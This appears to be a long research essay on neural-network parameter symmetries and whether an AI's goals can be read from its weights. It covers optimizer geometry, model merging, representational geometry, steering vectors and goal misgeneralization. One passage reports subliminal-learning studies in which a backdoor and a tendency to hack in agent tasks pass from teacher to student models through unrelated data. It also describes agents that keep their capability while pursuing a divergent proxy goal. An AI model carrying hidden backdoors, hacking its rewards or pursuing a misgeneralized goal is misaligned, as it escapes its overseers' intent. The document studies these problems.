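Adam, a common optimizer, gives each weight its own step size. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the first step, this ratio is about ±1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so each of those weights moves by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient.

If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), Adam's first step is (1, 1), leaving out η and the minus sign. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (1.41, 2.83). Adam's step is still (1, 1), but rotating the original step gives (0, 1.41), so the two copies move in different directions. Reordering the weights only reorders the steps, and flipping a weight's sign flips its step, so Adam commutes with both. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that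 no other length-preserving change, except a combination of these, commutes with Adam. The proof uses a gradient that lies along one axis. For the steps to match after a change U, every nonzero entry of U must be 1 or −1, and since each column has length 1, it can have only one such entry.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers whose initial weights differed only by a rotation within each attention head. Under gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed about as close together as a pair that differed by a random perturbation of 10⁻⁷. Under Adam, the rotated pair separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair. By the end of training, their query–key products were 56% apart, so their functions had diverged too. Singh's measure does not show how much their predictions differed or whether they differed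 most on unfamiliar inputs.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that an optimizer's response to rotation can affect what a network learns. The task was to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it, so infinitely many matrices fitted the data. At their best learning rates, the four optimizers that commute with rotations each reached an error below 0.3 of the hidden matrix's size. None of the five that treat coordinates separately did, and Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58. All of them had fitted the measurements almost perfectly.

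Adam also fails to commute with rescaling, though for a different reason. Kim's smallest example has two weights, a and b, an output ab, and a loss that pushes the output towards 0. The settings (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) both give an output of 1. One Adam step with η = 0.1 lowers each weight by 0.1, so the output becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from the first setting and 4.9 × 0.1 = 0.49 from the second. To commute with rescaling, the step would have to be larger for the large weight and smaller for the small one. Kim proves that the problem affects every standard optimizer that updates each block of weights from that block's own gradients with a shared learning rate.

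### Fine-tuning A and A′ on the same example

Networks A and A′ both score the yellow line at 1, the yellow gem at 0.8 and the red line at 0.2. Suppose we train each network further on the yellow line alone until it scores the line at 2. Training can change all six weights, which are the two readouts and each hidden unit's weights on yellowness and line shape. Two of the incoming weights start at zero.

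The calculation uses the derivative of the yellow line's score with respect to each weight. In A, the derivative is 1 for each readout, 0.8 for each of the colour unit's incoming weights and 0.2 for each of the shape unit's. The squares of these derivatives add up to 3.36, so a gradient descent step that moves each weight by its derivative divided by 3.36 raises the score by 1, to first order.

Three of these changes raise the gem's score. The colour readout contributes 1 × 1, the colour unit's weight on yellowness 0.8 × 0.8, and the shape unit's new weight on yellowness 0.2 × 0.2. They add up to 1.68, half of 3.36, so the gem gains 0.5 and ends at 1.3. The red line gains the other 0.5 and ends at 0.7.

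In A′, the shape unit's activation on the yellow line is 5, so the derivative for its readout is 5 and its square is 25. The squares now add up to 27.28. The gem's share is 1.64, which raises its score by 0.06 to 0.86. The red line's share is 25.64, which raises its score by 0.94 to 1.14.

| Starting weights and optimizer | Yellow line | Yellow gem | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, A or A′ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
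| A, gradient descent | 2 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| A′, gradient descent | 2 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Balanced copy, gradient descent | 2 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| A, one Adam step | 2 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| A′, one Adam step | 2 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

After the same lesson, A prefers the gem and A′ prefers the red line. Both still score the yellow line at 2 and the empty square at 0. The two networks came from one orbit, and after fine-tuning they are still training-equivalent but compute different functions. The description "fetch yellow things" now predicts the choices of only one of them.

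The first-order figures hold up when training takes many small steps. This case has an exact solution, in which A ends at 1.31 and 0.69, and A′ at 0.86 and 1.14. Under Adam, A′ comes close to a tie but still prefers the gem. With a rescaling of 10 instead of 5, its preference reverses under Adam too, at about 0.94 against 1.06.

In the balanced copy in the table, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size. Kim uses the same convention for pairs of matrices. It removes the ambiguity because A and A′ have the same balanced form, apart from the order of their units. But the balanced copy's result, 1.4 and 0.6, differs from the results for both A and A′. Changing the learning rates in A′ can also make it match A during further training. Under gradient descent, the shape unit in A′ needs a rate 25 times higher for its incoming weights and 25 times lower for its readout. Predicting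 a network's goal after more training therefore requires its weights and the optimizer's settings, even if its present choices on every input are known.

The example exaggerates in several ways. I chose the factor of 5 by hand, and the toy networks have no biases and no other layers. The reversal also needs a large change in the score. On the first-order figures, it happens only once the yellow line's score passes 1.68. Most importantly, the yellow line is not a distinguishing situation, so the starting weights and the optimizer alone determine the division between colour and shape. A single red line with its intended score would have constrained both copies.

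Such large factors seem to be uncommon in real networks. When Zhang and colleagues matched the attention matrices of two models before merging them, they also allowed each pair to be rescaled, and reported that the best factor was usually close to 1.

### Averaging separately trained networks

Engineers sometimes merge two networks into one of the same size by averaging their weights. The result depends on how each network orders its units. For example, averaging A with a copy that differs only in the order of its two hidden units gives a network with two identical units, each with incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and a readout of 0.5. This network scores the yellow line at 1, as both originals do, but it scores the gem and the red line at 0.5 each. It has lost A's preference for yellow, and this change can't be detected from the training data. Putting the copy's units in the same order as A's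 before averaging gives back A.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, gave three algorithms for reordering the units of one trained network to match another's. They argued that, after such reordering, good solutions often lie in nearly a single basin, a connected region of low loss. For image classifiers trained independently on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found matched pairs with no rise in loss on the straight line between them. They also gave a counterexample to the single-basin idea. To merge more than two networks, their method matches each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself have a high loss, and merges the networks in pairs instead.

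Matching has helped less with transformers. Zhang and colleagues rotated the attention heads of one model towards another's. For two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the plain average from 7.6% to 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the best merging method they tried, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 32.5%. For language models, one merged model's score for recognising names in unfamiliar text rose from 10.8 to 23.3, but several other scores did not change. Those language models had started from the same pre-trained weights, so their coordinates probably already matched fairly well.

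### Networks built with fewer symmetries

Removing symmetries is one way to find out what they do in training. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, froze some of each unit's incoming weights at random values, choosing different positions for each unit. Reordering the units then changes the function, because the frozen weights stay where they are.

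Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks and measured the *barrier*, the loss at the midpoint between their weights minus the average of their own losses. For a wide image classifier on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 2.64 for ordinary networks, 0.51 after matching with Git Re-Basin and 0.03 for the networks with frozen weights. For a narrower version, the barriers were 3.29, 2.04 and 0.93. They suggest that Git Re-Basin may fail to find the best order of neurons, that symmetries other than reordering matter, or that the frozen weights help in some other way.

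Freezing weights also made it easier to predict a network's test accuracy from its raw weights. A plain classifier explained 33% of the variation in accuracy for ordinary networks and 59% for networks with frozen weights. This supports the suspicion that the arbitrary numbering of units makes it harder to read goals from raw weights, but the evidence is not conclusive because encoders that already ignore the order of units also improved.

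Removing symmetries did not make training reach the same weights every time. Pairs of networks trained without symmetries were often about as far apart as ordinary pairs, even though the networks between them in weight space performed well. A low barrier also doesn't establish that two networks share a goal, because it measures loss on data like the training data. On such data, the toy networks A and B have a barrier of zero despite their opposite preferences.

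### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A network's starting weights can also determine what it learns from data that seem unrelated to the result. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a teacher model with some trait produces material unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the material acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic set-up, in which the teacher is given a prompt saying that it is obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. The student trains only on the numbers, yet it sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model.

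According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), they explained it by shared initialization, and they did not find transfer between models that had started from different weights. The core of the explanation fits in a few lines. Suppose that the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + d, with d small. On an input x their outputs differ by J(x)d, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves along J(x)ᵀJ(x)d. The overlap of this step with d is

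d · J(x)ᵀJ(x)d = |J(x)d|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input, the student does not move away from the teacher, and it usually moves towards it. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the student's derivatives differ from the teacher's and the guarantee disappears.

A student therefore acquires a preference for cats from the numbers only if it responds to them in the right way. The same was true of A and A′, where fine-tuning on yellow lines made one network prefer red lines and left the other preferring gems. Reordering a student's hidden units before training would not change the function it learns from the teacher's numbers, because gradient descent and Adam both commute with reordering. Rescaling the student might change it. Training students that are symmetric copies of the teacher's starting point would test this directly.

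Later experiments confirm the effect but find that it varies with the model and the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral8B and found that some traits transferred more strongly than others, and that the effect was nearly absent in one model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight new training tasks, but when the training material consisted of summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that behaviours can transfer as well as preferences, including a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) and a tendency to hack in a task where the model acts as an agent, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up.

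Teacher and student may not need to start from the same weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect appears most consistently when both derive from the same model, but that it can transfer between models if the teacher is asked about a broad range of topics. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied one factor at a time in language models without chat training, and found that teacher and student need not share initial weights, data order, training text, size or architecture. Shared weights cannot explain transfer between different architectures. Models trained on similar text may learn similar associations between numbers and animals. If so, part of the signal is in the data and would remain after any change of coordinates.

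## One function, different internal representations

The symmetric copies considered so far differ only in how their hidden units are ordered, scaled or rotated, so a researcher can rewrite a probe from one copy for use on another. But two networks can also compute the same function when one contains features that the other lacks. For example, network A computes 0.8 relu(x1) + 0.2 relu(x2) from an object's yellowness (x1) and line shape (x2). If we add two hidden units that both compute relu(x3), where x3 is the object's roundness, with readouts of 5 and −5, their contributions cancel and every object keeps the score it had in A.

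A probe could now find information about roundness in the hidden layer. Raising only one of the new units by 1 changes the score by 5, while raising the colour unit by 1 changes it by only 0.8. An experimenter might conclude that the network pursues round things, even though its score never depends on roundness. Transport cannot resolve this, because A has no roundness feature for a rewritten probe to detect.

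### Adding, copying and rescaling features

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, classify this kind of freedom for networks with one hidden layer. They count such additions as symmetries, so their orbits are larger than those in the earlier sections and contain networks with different numbers of hidden units. They call one unit's list of activations over a set of test inputs a *feature*. They prove that any combination of these symmetries acts on the hidden layer through three operations and their inverses: adding a feature, as with roundness; duplicating a feature, for example by replacing the colour unit with two copies whose readouts are 0.5 and 0.3; and scaling a feature while scaling its readout inversely.

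Some features cannot be removed without changing the function. Each relu unit switches on at a boundary in the space of inputs. Each unit's contribution to its boundary is its readout times the size of its incoming weights, including the bias. If the contributions of all units sharing a boundary sum to a nonzero value, the features there are *essential*, and every network in the orbit has at least one unit at that boundary. That unit may be active on the opposite side of the boundary, because relu(z) = relu(−z) + z and other units can supply the z term. If the sum is zero, as for the roundness pair, the features are *auxiliary*.

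The distinction affects a common way of comparing networks with each other and with brains. Researchers present a set of inputs and take the inner product of the activation vectors for each pair. The resulting table is the network's *representational geometry*, a record of which inputs produce similar activations. Theiss and colleagues split each entry into two sums:

similarity(i, j) = Σ γ_k f_k(i) f_k(j) + Σ γ_m u_m(i) u_m(j).

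Here the f are essential features, the u are auxiliary ones, and rescaling can set each γ to any positive number. An auxiliary feature has no effect on the output, but with a large enough γ it largely determines the table's entries.

Theiss and colleagues demonstrate this on XOR, a task in which the network must tell pairs of inputs with the same sign from pairs with opposite signs. They trained 1,000 networks with two relu units each on the four points (±1, ±1). Of these, 296 reached almost zero loss, and they fell into six types, three in each of two families. Rescaled to whole numbers, one type from each family computes

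C(x) = 2 relu(x2 − x1) − relu(x2 − x1 + 2) + 1,

D(x) = relu(2 − x1 − x2) − 2 relu(−x1 − x2) − 1.

C and D both give −1 when the inputs' signs match and +1 when they differ. At the centre of the square, (0, 0), C gives −1 and D gives +1, so the networks are training-equivalent but compute different functions.

Suppose C has a third hidden unit that computes 3 relu(2 − x1 − x2), a scaled-up copy of a unit in D, and has a readout weight of 0. This unit changes the geometry of C's hidden representation but doesn't change C's output on any input.

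| Pair of inputs | C | D | C with the extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The columns for C and D have a correlation of −0.03. With the extra unit, C's geometry has a correlation of 0.99 with D's and 0.08 with its own earlier geometry. So two networks with exactly the same function can have nearly unrelated geometries, and two networks that disagree at the centre can have almost the same geometry. A and B are a simpler example of networks that share a geometry but behave differently. Their hidden activations are identical for every object, but their readouts differ, and so do their preferences.

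Theiss and colleagues prove that adding hidden units to a relu network widens the range of possible correlations between its geometry and any fixed reference, until the range reaches limits that do not depend on the function. If the inputs have enough dimensions, these limits are −1 and 1. For ten test images, 44 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation as close to either limit as one likes. Fewer networks can do harder tasks, which might narrow the range, but engineers may offset this by building larger networks for those tasks.

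These results concern which networks exist, and Theiss and colleagues do not measure how many auxiliary features larger networks acquire in training. The trained XOR networks had only two hidden units, which left no room for such features. Theiss and colleagues also do not claim that their symmetries cover every network with the same function. Deeper networks can vary in further ways across layers without changing the function.

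### What the smallest weights determine

A function can still determine one geometry if some criterion selects among the networks that compute it. Theiss and colleagues consider the networks in an orbit that have the smallest sum of squared weights. If essential features alone can reproduce the function without cancelling each other, these networks have no auxiliary features, which would add weight and contribute nothing. Each essential feature then affects the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the function.

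Two conditions together guarantee that the geometry is unique, however many hidden units one adds. The first is that the activation rule has a linear part, as relu does. The second is that the essential features are independent, meaning that if one multiplies each feature's incoming weights by its readouts, none of the resulting matrices is a weighted sum of the others. All six types of XOR network meet both conditions. The conditions are not necessary, because the geometry is also unique when the activation rule is the absolute value, which has no linear part. In that case, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights does not change its activations.

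Network A also meets them. Its smallest version is the balanced copy from the fine-tuning example, with weights of size √0.8 for colour and √0.2 for shape. The yellow line then has an inner product of 0.8 with the yellow gem and 0.2 with the red line. For network B, these two values are swapped. So among the smallest networks, the geometry does show which feature the network prefers.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes networks in this direction. But it competes with the loss, so it can change the function as well as the weights, and training may stop before the weights reach the minimum. Theiss and colleagues also tried penalising the activations on the test inputs instead of the incoming weights. This gives similar results, except that sometimes no smallest network exists. For example, if a relu unit is off for every test input, its incoming weights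 can grow without increasing the penalty while its readout shrinks towards zero.

### Networks whose outputs nearly agree

Two trained networks rarely give exactly the same outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) in the last hidden layer and assign a vector g(y) to each possible output y, such as a next word. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Many language models and image classifiers have this form.

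If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span every dimension, then an invertible linear map takes one model's f to the other's, so transport works in the last layer. This result is compatible with the freedom in the XOR networks, because auxiliary features need directions that do not affect the readouts. For example, raising both units of the roundness pair together leaves the score unchanged. A language model with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 possible next tokens probably has no such direction in its last layer. Nielsen and colleagues do not extend the result to earlier layers.

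The result fails if the two models only nearly agree. The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models with tiny KL divergence and very different representations. In the first model, the vectors g(y) have equal length and point in different directions, and each f(x) is closest in angle to the vector of its correct label. The second model shuffles these vectors among the labels and moves each f(x) to the same angle from its label's new vector, so both models still rank the same label first. Lengthening all the g(y) vectors in both models makes them more certain of that label, which shrinks the KL divergence towards zero without moving the f(x). For suitable shuffles, no linear map turns one set of f(x) into the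 other.

| Arrow length | KL divergence | Log-likelihood variance distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

The last column would be 1 if a linear map matched the two sets of representations. KL divergence mostly misses the difference between the models because it gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one model gives a photo probabilities of 0.9998 for cat, 0.00019 for dog and 0.00001 for truck, and the other swaps the values for dog and truck. Their KL divergence is only about 0.0005, but one model gives dog 19 times the probability of truck and the other does the reverse. These second choices are part of the function, so the two models do not behave quite the same way, and the difference would be obvious if cat were ruled out.

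The distance in the table's third column does reflect these second choices. To compute it, Nielsen and colleagues choose a reference output. For each other output, they take its log probability under each model and divide it by the standard deviation, over inputs, of its log odds against the reference. They then subtract one model's result from the other's and find how much the difference varies over inputs. They do the same for the reference output, and again with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged. The *log-likelihood variance distance* is the largest of these values, apart from two terms with a very small weight that make it a proper distance. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations (0 for a perfect match) is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions.

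This guarantee is weak for large models. With 768 dimensions, ε must be below about 0.00065 for the bound to be informative. It is also too loose for the image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Two of them had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but arranged the classes differently. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. This is evidence that models with similar accuracy can have different representations. However, the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so they are not a natural example of nearly equal distributions. The classifiers also had two-dimensional representations, so ten classes had to share a plane. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations, so the constructed pairs may not represent large trained models.

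### When the alignment map does the work

Researchers who claim to have found a goal inside a network often mean that some part of its activations plays a role in an algorithm. *Causal abstraction* tests such claims. Suppose the hypothesis is that a maze agent first locates the cheese and then plans a route. The researcher runs the agent on one maze, replaces the part thought to hold the cheese's position with its value from another maze, and checks whether the agent moves as the algorithm would after the same replacement. The success rate over many such swaps is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The researcher can swap a set of units directly, or first use an invertible function, the *alignment map*, to convert the activations to new coordinates and swap some of those.

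*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm with the right outputs matches almost any network. The theorem has five conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. In every layer, some activations must lead to each possible output. The network must have enough layers and units to line up with the algorithm's steps, and it must already solve the task. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by detecting the input and selecting activations that lead to the algorithm's answer.

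The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences in which two people meet and one gives something to the other. The algorithm under test picks the recipient based on which of two orders the names come in. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

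On a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, linear maps could no longer recover the algorithm's variables in the third layer of a trained network, while non-linear maps recovered them almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even when the network's weights were random. For one algorithm, every map reached only about 50% accuracy, though further experiments suggested that the maps were not powerful enough.

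The maps generalised to new examples, but they failed in a version of the sentence task whose test set contained new names. This failure is the best reply to the dilemma, because a map that had found the model's own variable for name order should also work for unfamiliar names. Another reply is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that assumption but say they cannot justify it formally, and they cite evidence that some features are stored non-linearly.

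A test restricted to linear maps should also give the same result for a network and its symmetric copies. These experiments used only rotations and reflections. If a symmetry rescales the hidden units, the corresponding map for the rescaled network may be neither, so a network could pass the test while a symmetric copy fails it. Allowing every invertible linear map avoids this problem.

The fewer limits there are on the map, the weaker the evidence is that a search has found a goal module. Running the same search on a network with random weights is therefore a useful control, because if it succeeds there too, its success on the trained agent is poor evidence about what the agent learned. Mini and colleagues' evidence for cheese-tracking channels is strong by this standard, because they edited the activations directly and fitted no map that could have supplied a missing computation. But their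 edits did not establish what the agent computes from the cheese's position.

The choice of inputs also limits the test. On the training objects alone, "take the yellower object" and "take the more line-like object" both match network A's choices, so even perfect alignment with one would not rule out the other.

### Many steering vectors, one effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that many different steering vectors have the same effect on behaviour. If a vector makes a model more polite, that therefore doesn't show that the vector is the model's own representation of politeness. In Network A, for example, adding 1 to the colour unit raises the score by 0.8, and so does adding 4 to the shape unit. The two steering vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 4), differ by (1, −4). With readouts of 0.8 and 0.2, adding this difference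 changes the score by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The directions with no effect on the output make up the *null space*.

In a language model, the layers after the steered one are non-linear, so Venkatesh and Kurapath use an approximation. Adding αv to the activations, with α small, changes the raw output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J contains the derivative of every output score with respect to every activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same approximate effect as v.

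The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show that such a v₀ exists. J changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt at once. J also has tens of thousands of rows, one for each possible token, and only a few thousand columns, so its null space may contain only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that only a few directions have much effect, and they estimate the number from how the activations vary over 200 prompts. But this variation shows which directions the activations occupy, and later layers could still respond strongly to the others. They acknowledge that they did not verify the connection between variation and effect. Their figures are also inconsistent. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, they report 57 significant dimensions out of 4,096, which would leave a null space of 98.6%, but they report 94%.

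Their main experiment used Llama and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, such as formality, they computed v as the average difference in activations between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v and compared the text produced using v with the text produced using the sum. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Over ten random vectors, the average size of d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They treat the two vectors' effects as equivalent when the size of d is below 0.2.

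The meaning of this result depends on the length of v, which the averaging formula does not determine. If v is 10 units long, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees and lengthens it by half a percent, so similar behaviour is unsurprising. If v has length 1, the same addition turns it by 45 degrees, and similar behaviour would be a significant finding.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured how much the model's next-token scores changed. A vector in the null space would not change them. Dividing their figures shows that the perpendicular vectors shifted Llama's scores by 54% to 84% as much as v did, and Qwen's by 85% to 105%. They emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length caused a larger shift, but that replacement removes v's effect as well as adding another. If all these vectors had equally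 large, unrelated effects, the shift from a perpendicular vector would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the shift from the replacement. Qwen's five ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73, as one would expect with no null space.

A small d is also weak evidence of equivalence. With 100 independent scores in each condition, two identical treatments would differ by about 0.11 on average through chance alone, so the observed values are compatible with no difference. But each estimate would have a margin of error of about ±0.28, which is wider than the 0.2 threshold. Showing equivalence would require choosing in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then checking that the whole confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. Comparing d with the effect of v itself would also help, since two vectors that barely change a trait will produce similar scores whatever their directions.

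This concern applies to the most striking result, two vectors for sentiment in Llama that pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but whose effects differed by only 0.19. One of them came from principal component analysis, which finds a direction of greatest variation but leaves its sign arbitrary. Under the linear approximation, reversing the vector would reverse its effect, so the similar effects could mean that neither vector did much.

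Other results support equivalence less strongly. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random directions for each trait, the average d for sentiment was 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen. In a test across different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these higher values to noisier classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation in the denominator of d, so it does not readily explain a large d.

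Network A shows that more than one steering vector can work. It is unclear how much of this freedom real language models have, because the experiments do not distinguish between a direction the model ignores and a perturbation that was just small.

### Whether the difference is a difference in goal

Two agents can choose the same action in every possible situation but have different internals. If a goal is a disposition to behave in certain ways, as on the predictive and robust readings, these agents have the same goal. On this view, the extra unit in C and the roundness pair in A are details of construction, like the different circuits in two calculators that give the same answers.

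The main objection comes from an argument about intelligence that the philosopher Ned Block made in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. In conversation, it would be as convincing as an intelligent person, but it would only be looking up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

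The same argument applies to goals. One maze agent might locate the cheese, compare routes and take the shortest, while another looks up its move in a table copied from the first agent's choices. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the first agent has an internal objective and the second does not, though both make the same moves in every maze.

A defender of the behavioural view can reply that such tables are too large to exist. A 13 × 13 grid in which each square is either open or a wall has 2^169 possible layouts, about 7 × 10^50, though many are not usable mazes. A network that does well in mazes it never saw must have some shorter method. This is a good reason to doubt that trained agents are lookup tables, but Block's argument requires only that such a table be possible. The reply also does not address two compact networks that make the same choices by different methods.

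The other side can point out that the two agents respond differently to editing. If someone changes the planner's objective in one place, from cheese to gem, it will head for gems in every maze. The table has no such place, so someone would have to rewrite its entries one by one. Those who define goals by behaviour can reply that this shows how hard it is to give the agent a new goal, but leaves open what its present goal is. Both sides describe the edited agents correctly, so they disagree partly about which facts the word "goal" should cover.

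It is harder for the internal view to say which internal state is the goal. If a network meets the conditions of Sutter and colleagues, flexible enough alignment maps could match it both to a planning algorithm and to a rival algorithm with the same outputs. Identifying the goal with only the essential features would not distinguish two networks in the same orbit, because these features have the same boundaries and total contributions in every network of the orbit. To distinguish them, the internal view needs facts about the order of computation, such as whether a network represents several routes before it chooses one. The theory of Theiss and colleagues covers networks with a single hidden layer and does not address these facts.

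How much the dispute matters depends on what someone plans to do with the network. Knowing the function is enough to predict the choices of an agent that nobody will alter, but removing a goal by deleting a component requires knowing the mechanism. In the version of network A with the roundness pair, deleting the unit whose readout is −5 leaves the other unit's +5 in place, and the network starts fetching round things, which it had never preferred.

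## Networks that agree in training and differ elsewhere

Networks that give identical outputs on every input make the same choices everywhere, but this is not guaranteed when their outputs match only on the training inputs.

### Exact and approximate agreement

Let P be the training distribution. Two networks with weights θ and θ′ *agree exactly* in training if

f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every input x that P can produce.

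They *agree within a tolerance* ε if the size of the difference, averaged over P, is at most ε:

E_P |f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)| ≤ ε.

Exact agreement depends only on which inputs can occur in training, while approximate agreement also depends on how often they occur. Two networks can have a small average difference but disagree strongly on a rare input. Suppose one training object in a hundred is a yellow gem and the rest are yellow lines or empty squares. If networks A and B score the gem 0.6 apart and agree on everything else, their average difference is 0.006. A limit on the largest difference would detect this disagreement, but training usually minimises an average.

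Approximate agreement does not sort networks into separate groups, because F can be within 0.01 of G and G within 0.01 of H while F and H are 0.02 apart. A set of approximately equivalent networks therefore depends on the starting network, whereas an orbit is the same whichever member one starts from.

Researchers often compare agents by their choices or rewards instead of their raw outputs. A network that doubles all of A's scores gives almost every object a different score than A does but makes the same choices. Two maze agents that walk round a block on opposite sides make different choices but may earn the same reward. In the theorems below, agents are equally acceptable if each earns the maximum reward that any policy could earn in training, or close to it.

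### The two toy networks compared

Network A computes 0.8 relu(x1) + 0.2 relu(x2), and network B computes 0.2 relu(x1) + 0.8 relu(x2), where x1 is yellowness and x2 is line shape.

| Object | Features | Score from A | Score from B | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 | Yes |
| Empty square | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Yellow gem | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
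| Red line | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |

Networks A and B agree exactly in training but rank the gem and the red line in opposite orders. No exact symmetry maps one to the other, because exact symmetries preserve a network's outputs, and A scores the gem at 0.8 while B scores it at 0.2.

"Fetch yellow things" and "fetch lines" both predict every training choice of both networks, so on the predictive reading, measured in training, both goals fit both networks. On the robust reading the networks have different goals, because only "fetch yellow things" predicts A's choice between a gem and a red line, and only "fetch lines" predicts B's.

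### Goals that share their best policies in training

Friedl and colleagues formally define this kind of ambiguity. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two reward functions, U and Ũ, if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The toy example meets this definition because each training choice is between a yellow line and an empty square, and taking the yellow line is the only optimal choice under either goal.

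A second definition covers situations outside training. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, in some situation, every optimal policy for Ũ scores far lower on U than the best policy for U. Friedl and colleagues do not specify how much lower the score must be. In the toy example, an agent that always takes the yellower object chooses a gem over a red line and earns nothing if the reward is for lines.

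Their impossibility lemma is about training that may output any agent that acts optimally in the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such training may output an agent that competently pursues Ũ in new situations. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ in every possible version of the environment. Training may output this agent because the two goals have the same optimal policies in the training distributions, so its policies there are also optimal for U. Where the goals diverge, it does very badly on U and perfectly on Ũ. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, since the agent has lost none of its capability.

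The proof needs every policy that is optimal for Ũ to be optimal for U as well, but not the reverse. A proxy can therefore be stricter than the intended goal and still meet this condition. For example, if the designers reward reaching the cheese by any route, an agent that wants to reach it along the left-hand wall will earn full reward in any maze where such a route exists.

### Honest agents and evaluation simulators

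Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. The problem is to train an AI system to report what it believes, including about facts its developers cannot observe. In one of their examples, an AI predicts whether pieces of code are correct and earns a reward when its answer matches a human engineer's judgement.

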